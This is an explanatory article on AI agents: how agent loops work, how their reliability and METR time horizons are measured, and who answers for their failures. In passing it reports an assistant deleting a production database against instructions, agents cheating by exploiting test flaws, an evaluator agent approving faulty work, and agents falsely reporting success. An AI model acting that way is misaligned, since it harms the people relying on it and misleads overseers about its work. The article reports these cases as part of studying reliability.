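# Autonomous AI agents: reliability on long tasks, earning money, and who answers for them

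## What agents are and how their reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out successive actions towards a goal. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, which a person then has to act on. An agent can run commands on a computer, edit files, search the web or issue a refund without waiting for a person between actions. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers, gather research and operate ordinary programs through their on-screen interfaces. The longer an agent works alone, the more its reliability matters, and the more it matters who answers for any damage it causes.

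### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program assembles a text, called the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model replies with a message that doesn't request a tool.

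The scaffold, which engineers often call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs the loop. It supplies the standing instructions, lists the available tools, and sets which folders the agent may change and when it needs a person's permission. Because the scaffold affects the result, a test of an agent always tests a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

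The scaffold has to manage memory because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Codex resends the job's history with each call, but the history keeps growing, and every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call. When the history passes a threshold, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Other scaffolds clear the window and start afresh from a written handover. Both methods discard information, and it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a scaffold that avoids this loss by keeping a complete log outside the context window, so the model can fetch parts of it when needed.

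A scaffold can also divide the work among sub-agents, each with its own instructions. In one experiment, an engineer at Anthropic used three to build whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. The engineer asked for a program for making retro video games. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, produced something that looked right at first, but the game's characters did not respond to input. The three-agent version produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The evaluator had needed several rounds of tuning, because in early runs it found real faults but approved the work anyway.

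That is one comparison on one request, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is. A given scaffold also becomes less useful as models change. Anthropic built context resets into an earlier scaffold because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too soon as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were useless.

### One task, and where it can fail

Suppose the checkout page of a small online shop fails for some customers, and the owner tells an agent to fix it and put the repaired site live. The scaffold adds this request to its standing instructions and sends the prompt to the model. The model might first request the error log. It then requests the file named in the log, followed by a change to a line that mishandles foreign postcodes. It next requests a run of the site's automated tests, and one fails. The scaffold adds the failure report to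 the prompt like any other result, the model requests a second change, and this time the tests pass. A deployment command copies the new version to the public server. The agent loads the live page, finds that it works, and ends by telling the owner that the checkout is repaired.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the model misreads the log, everything after that builds on the wrong diagnosis. The server may time out during deployment, but the agent can recover if a good scaffold passes the error back to the model, which can then request another try. On a longer job, compaction might drop the owner's remark that the price list must not change. The agent might also stop early, with the fix written but not deployed.

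A false report of success is harder to notice. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, the record of everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. For the shop, the outcome is whether customers abroad can now pay. Passing tests are only partial evidence of that, since the tests may not include a foreign postcode.

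An agent can also cause damage beyond its task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the kind on which a live service runs, despite instructions that forbade it. A shop that could survive a failed repair for a day might go out of business if it lost its order records.

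### Capability and reliability

A single success rate does not show most of these differences. Capability is whether an agent can complete a task, and evaluators usually report it as average success. Reliability is whether the agent behaves dependably. Rabanser and colleagues base their definition of reliability on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated it as separate from average performance. They divide it into four parts and measure them with twelve metrics. Consistency means that repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome. Robustness means that small changes, such as a reworded instruction or a renamed database field, do not disrupt the work. Predictability means that the agent's confidence ratings distinguish its successes from its failures. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that harm stays limited when the agent fails.

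Two measures with confusingly similar names deal with consistency. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Here k counts attempts at the whole task, not steps within one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts at a task, the probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. Its pass@5, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds, is therefore 99.97%. Its pass^5, the probability that all five succeed, is 0.8^5, or 33%. To reach a pass^5 of 99%, the agent would have to succeed on about 99.8% of single attempts.

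The right measure depends on the job. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep a version that works should look at pass@5, if the versions are easy to check. For a shop that lets an agent issue refunds, pass^k is more useful because the agent gets only one attempt with each customer.

The formulas also assume independence, which real agents often lack. For example, two agents could both score 80% on a set of 100 tasks, the first by succeeding every time on 80 of them and never on the other 20, and the second by succeeding four times in five on every task. Over five runs of each task, the first agent would pass all five on 80 tasks, and the second would do so on about 33. The first is easier to use because its owner can learn which 20 tasks not to give it, but retries will never help it with those 20. Both agents have the same average, so evaluators have to run each task several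 times to distinguish them.

### The time horizon

Another widely quoted measure, the time horizon, combines success with task length. It is the length of task that an agent has a stated chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%, where length means the time a human expert needs. The evaluation group METR estimates it by fitting a curve to its test results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent's time horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take a two-hour horizon to mean that the agent can run alone for two hours. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, or run all night on something else and make no progress. In a note for METR (2026), a main author of the original research describes the horizon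 as an amount of serial human labour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) observes that the measure is appealing because it puts AI capability into units people can interpret.

A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model added to its results in August 2025, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about a third. On the rest, its results varied from run to run, so one success did not guarantee another. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six runs in a row would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of tasks, so GPT-5 was much more consistent than its average suggests.

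### Who stands behind an agent

When the shop's agent fails, several parties may have contributed. The developer is the company or group that trains the model. The scaffold maker writes the software that runs the loop, and may be a different company. For example, OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, which Bolin notes works with any model service that offers the same interface. A hosting company supplies the computers that run the model, the loop or both. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent, gives it its goal and access, and can stop it. The user is whoever makes requests of the agent or relies on its work, often with no control over its settings. The shop owner is both operator and user. If the owner hires a web agency to run the agent, the agency becomes the operator.

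One company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic's Managed Agents service, for example, provides the model, the scaffold and the hosting. The roles can also be split among several parties, as when an operator downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may copy), adds a free scaffold, rents computers from another firm and connects outside tools. The limits on the agent then come from several places too. Codex's sandbox, which restricts what a tool may access, covers only the command tool that Codex provides, so outside tools have to enforce their own limits.

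Accountability means that others can make an identifiable person or organisation explain, stop and pay for what an agent does. Explaining an agent's conduct requires a record of what it received and did, so the scaffold has to produce a log and the operator or host has to keep it. To stop the agent, the operator can end the run and withdraw the agent's passwords, and a host can shut down the machine. A developer can cut off a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded. Payment requires a legal person with money or insurance, and a way to connect the agent to that person.

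Finding out why an agent failed can be difficult even inside one company. In an early version of Managed Agents, Anthropic kept the log, the scaffold and the agent's workspace in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. Its engineers couldn't tell whether a problem came from a bug in the scaffold, data lost on the network or a failed container, and investigating often meant entering a container that also held customers' data. Anthropic has since separated the parts and moved the log outside the container. An operator who has assembled an agent from four suppliers' systems has the same problem but no authority to redesign those systems.

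### What is in dispute

The trends for METR's 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, and METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, so in this sense it expects reliability to improve with capability. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), still reports fast gains, though according to its full title these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that accuracy rose substantially while reliability improved only slightly. These findings can both be true because an 80% horizon measures average success, and an agent can raise its average without getting better at recognising its own failures.

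The disagreement is about what happens near the top of the scale. In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft of the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes unattended work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach them. They concede that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in about three years, but they distrust this projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

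Whether agents can earn more than they cost depends partly on how reliable they are. An agent's income has to cover its inference cost (the cost of running the model while the agent works), the wages of anyone who checks the output, and the cost of the mistakes that get through. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but still be unacceptable on its own. Review makes the agent safer to use but reduces the savings. A more elaborate scaffold also reduces the savings if it multiplies the cost by 20.

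People also disagree about whether anyone can still be held responsible for what an agent does. Some think that cheap, capable agents, assembled from parts that belong to different companies, will leave victims unable to find an operator. *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a September 2026 opinion piece by Gebru and Bender in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argues that when companies talk of models running out of control, they shift their own responsibility onto the product and hide who is responsible. This argument is easiest to accept when one known company trains, hosts and sells the agent. It is harder to apply when an anonymous operator uses a downloaded model, because the companies that a court could find may have had no power to stop what the agent did.

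## The case that long tasks are coming within reach

People who expect agents to take on longer work rely mainly on one series of measurements. In early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes about half the time. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take about twelve hours at the same rate. METR, which produced both figures, calls this task length a model's time horizon. Between those dates, the time horizon of the best models doubled every few months. If the doubling continues, agents will soon handle tasks that take people weeks.

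### How METR arrives at a horizon

METR first times how long people take to complete its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have results that a program can mark as right or wrong. Some take a person only seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, describes one that takes about eight hours, in which the person speeds up a Python program by using a graphics processor. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four, so a slow attempt counts for less than it would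 in an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so it compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the same work takes someone who already knows the code. It also requires a long task to be a single piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. A better example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

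METR then connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six separate times on each task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Earlier results often used eight runs per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the test, and re-score them where necessary.

The last step turns the passes and failures into a horizon. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry gives the formula for the probability p that an agent completes a task of human length t:

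p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

This is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

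horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term 1/p − 1 equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on the slope, β. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with β = 0.5 it is a sixteenth. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of about 5.5 corresponds to a slope of about 0.8.

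The 80% figure is read off the fitted curve, which has only two parameters, rather than measured separately. METR has pointed out that an agent can therefore get a lower 80% horizon by improving on very hard tasks, because its new successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve.

### The series so far

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. The table shows 50% horizons on this suite with 95% confidence intervals.

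| Model | Added to METR's results | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h |
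| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 16 h or more | 8.5 h to 55 h |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to a fifth. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A critic quoted that range in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) as proof that there were too few data for reliable conclusions. The extra long tasks in the new suite narrowed the interval, but its upper end was still more than twice the central estimate.

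The horizon's growth rate depends on the period measured. METR's March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3 times a year. On the January 2026 suite, the doubling time was still about 196 days over the whole period, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At the last two rates, the horizon grows about 7 times and 17 times a year. Some of the apparent speed-up came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

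In METR's 2025 paper, an exponential curve fit the trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR has not tried to predict a ceiling. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. The good fit therefore shows that growth had not slowed by then, but not where it might stop.

### Why the suite ran out of hard tasks

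To locate a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that the agent usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. By early 2026 METR had too few of the longer ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours.

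This shortage explains the lopsided interval for Opus 4.6. METR calculates its intervals by randomly resampling its task families, tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve to each sample. Some samples include few of the agent's failures on long tasks, so the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task METR had tested. The lower limit of 5.3 hours is more reliable because METR had many more tasks around that length.

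When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The interval for Mythos Preview lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two figures give little evidence of how much the newer model had improved. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, was also uncertain because it depended heavily on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting the tests. METR detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold.

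In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues addressed the shortage by adding a new set of tasks, TH2, and put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

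A doubling time of 3.6 months falls between METR's two January estimates of the recent rate, 2.9 months for models since 2024 and 4.3 months for models since 2023, so it is not evidence of a further speed-up. But growth continued after METR added longer tasks to its test suite, which weakens the suspicion that the steep rise of early 2026 appeared only because the suite had hardly any hard tasks left.

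### How far to trust the human times

Longer tasks again raise the problem of measuring how long people take to do them. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks had no valid human time.

For tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, Barry found that 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual timed attempts fell within a factor of about three. These errors inflate the measured horizon because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, so an agent that solves them gets too much credit. Barry added more noise to the data, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes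 to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry considers the result very uncertain. A cruder test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, reduced recent horizons by only 10–15%.

A few tasks can also change a horizon estimate substantially. METR keeps most of its suite private so that developers cannot train on it. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of public tasks in machine learning research, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at problems where the goal is a faster or better program. Even so, the estimate changes by almost five hours when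 a few tasks are removed, so it is too imprecise to quote to the minute.

The growth rate is much less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. If the human times for all the tasks were off in the same direction by the typical difference between two experts, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.

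METR's estimate of how quickly horizons double is firmer than its estimates of the horizons themselves. If METR has overestimated every task length by half, it has overestimated every horizon by half too, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler suggests one way this could happen, which the public data cannot rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger experts. Those experts would finish faster, so the hard tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would have underestimated recent growth.

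### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They kept the general form of the curve but replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function that could rise steeply in some places and gently in others. A second version also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. They then predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Both versions beat the standard approach on all twelve of their measures.

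They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so an agent that can do most 3-minute tasks can do most 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises with task length almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

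The flat stretch mainly affects the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and rescaled the results, they got almost exactly METR's series. METR's numbers may therefore be a better guide to how much more capable one model is than another than to how many hours of work an agent can do.

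Their warning about longer tasks matters more for the forecasts. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, horizons could jump from days to months with little improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply, the horizon could appear to stall while the models keep improving. Evaluators need to examine how difficulty varies with task length in each new suite, including TH2, to tell these cases apart.

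Fithian and Nguyen also found that repeated runs agree more than the standard curve implies. Every run had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, while the curve predicts about 60%. METR reported the same pattern for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. Running the same tasks more often therefore adds little information, so METR needs new tasks to narrow its intervals.

The choice of the logistic curve has a fairly small effect on the horizons. Barry tried about ten reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves rank the models in much the same order. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of results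 on one benchmark and cautions against reading them as measurements of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

### Higher success rates

An agent that succeeds half the time is of limited use without supervision, so the optimistic case also depends on horizons growing at higher success rates. METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also spoil the result, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred. METR still expects horizons at such rates to follow the trend it has seen at 50% and 80%.

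In METR's formula, this expectation means assuming that the slope stays the same from one model to the next. If it does, the horizon at each success rate is a fixed fraction of h, and all of them double together. With GPT-5's slope, the 99% horizon is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon, so GPT-5's 99% horizon would have been about half a minute when its 50% horizon was over two hours. Even if METR is right about the trend, agents would therefore reach 99% on two-hour tasks eight doublings after they reached 50%, or about three years later at 131 days per doubling.

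It is less clear whether the slope is constant. With METR's usual curve, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, the fraction was nearly a fifth. The 80% horizon therefore appears to be growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

Barry's note offers another explanation. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such tasks, so each failure counts heavily against the fit and flattens the curve. Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered record was strictly better.

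Barry tried several curves, and the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks had the same slope for every model. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% chance of completing a task of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% chance of completing one of a little over an hour and a half. The ratio between those two lengths is close to GPT-5's, which supports METR's expectation for success rates up to 80%.

It offers much less support for 99%, where the result depends on occasional failures on easy tasks. One of Barry's alternatives allowed for these failures by capping the probability of success at 99.5% for tasks of any length, a figure loosely inspired by research on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. An agent with this cap has no 99.9% horizon, because it would fail more than one time in a thousand on even the shortest task. METR's data cannot yet show whether the cap is real, or whether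 it rises as models improve.

### Extending the trend

Forecasts based on METR's series have been both too high and too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled some reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 had reached only a little over two hours. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast too low in January 2026, with a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, provided that horizons that long could still be measured.

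Reaching that number requires little more than the existing trend. If the length doubles every 3.6 months from 12 hours in February, it will be somewhat under 100 hours by the end of December.

Cotra also argues that the horizon may stop mattering once it is long enough. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour job such as finding the cause of a single failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. A simple browser game takes a day and has separate parts, but they affect each other so much that one person usually finishes faster than a team. For a month's work, a team can write a design, divide it into pieces and build several at once. Projects that take years almost always proceed this way. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the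 work, others would carry it out, and they would use written records in place of a shared memory.

There is already some evidence for this. Cotra cites agents that have written a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, and the jobs were unusually well specified. It is clear what a compiler must do to be correct, but most projects don't start with such a clear description. Cotra doubts that the division of labour would work completely, because teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project, and splitting six months of work cleanly enough for workers who don't might itself take two months. The argument also requires agents to succeed consistently. A project built from many parts needs all of them to work, so agents with a 50% success rate on each part would need a dependable way to find and redo the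 failures.

A bolder forecast is that the trend will speed up because AI now helps to build its successors. METR examined this from inside the company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

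Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecast of superintelligence within a year requires the pace to keep doubling, which a single doubling does not establish.

There is also reason to expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forecaster's response to the January suite, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from the score. Developers started from a low base, so they could expand this training quickly. Once it takes up a sizable fraction of their computing budgets, it can grow only as fast as those budgets, and the post predicts that horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no clear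 sign of a slowdown yet.

Critics also disagree about whether METR's measure understates or overstates progress. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that a fixed success rate such as 50% understates progress towards human level, and that it is fairer to compare agents with how people perform at each task length. By that standard, the post expected agents to match people on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or in late 2026 if the people were stronger. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the extrapolations are far too high, since at 80% success they are 33 and 41 times the horizons that OpenAI and Google, respectively, report from their own internal work.

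Better statistical analysis of the existing results will not settle how long the growth will last. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to the January data. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

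## The case that reliability lags behind capability

METR's horizons and ordinary benchmark scores are both based on counts of successes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that such counts leave out most of what people mean when they call a worker dependable. In their tests, accuracy (the share of tasks an agent gets right) rose much faster than reliability. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar scores, so the group thinks the problem is industry-wide. In an essay on the research, the group suggests that this lag in reliability may help explain why agents have changed the economy only gradually while their benchmark scores rose sharply. The group publishes its detailed scores online in the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

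### The twelve metrics

The group scores each part of reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
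| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | How well it holds up when the instructions have different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
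| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, the group runs each task several times and takes p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is

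(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. An agent can therefore be perfectly consistent and useless. The group chose this deliberately, to separate reliability from capability.

Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a ceiling of 1. Safety combines the frequency of violations with their severity:

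safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

On customer service tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule 6.4% of the time, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score in Princeton University's tracker is 0.96.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score alone. The group leaves safety out because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. This is sensible, but it also excludes one of the largest improvements from the overall score. On the same customer service tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, broke a rule 64% of the time, according to Princeton University.

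### How the group tested the agents

GAIA, one of the study's two benchmarks, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each has one correct answer, and people typically get more than 90% right. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and changes them, and it passes if the database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the remaining 26.

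Each agent in the study attempted every task five times. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the researchers set it to zero where the model allowed it. Runs still differed, because tiny rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic depend on things like how busy the server is.

For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five ways, imitating real users' typos and abbreviations. In other runs, the group changed date formats and field names, or injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for broken rules, so the safety scores depend on another model's judgment.

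The fault test was gentler than its 20% fault rate suggests. In the study's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. At those rates, only about 2% of calls would reach the agent as lasting failures. Most models scored close to 1 on this metric, but that is weak evidence that they would cope with a real outage.

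### Results in the final version

The table sets three recent models against earlier ones from the same companies, using the GAIA scores from Princeton University's tracker.

| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
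| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.3% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

GPT-5.5 got nearly twice as many answers right as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Most of its gain in overall reliability came from the fault test, where the score rose from 0.62 to 1. Opus 4.7 was more accurate than Opus 4.5 but slightly less reliable. The group describes both new models as no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. That description fits Opus 4.7 better than GPT-5.5, at least if GPT-5.5 is compared with the standard GPT-5.2 in the table rather than the extended-reasoning version the group also ran.

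Reliability rose more on τ-bench. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.89. Princeton University reports that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.1% and reliability from 0.81 to 0.86.

The size of the lag depends on the scale used to measure it. If each tenfold cut in unreliability is about as hard as the last, as the group expects, it makes sense to compare the share of remaining errors each new model removes with the share of remaining unreliability it removes. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro made half as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro but closed only about a fifth of the gap to perfect reliability. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 made 48% fewer errors than GPT-5.2 and closed about 42% of the reliability gap, so reliability lagged only slightly. The group's case is much stronger for open-ended tasks like GAIA's than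 for structured ones like τ-bench's.

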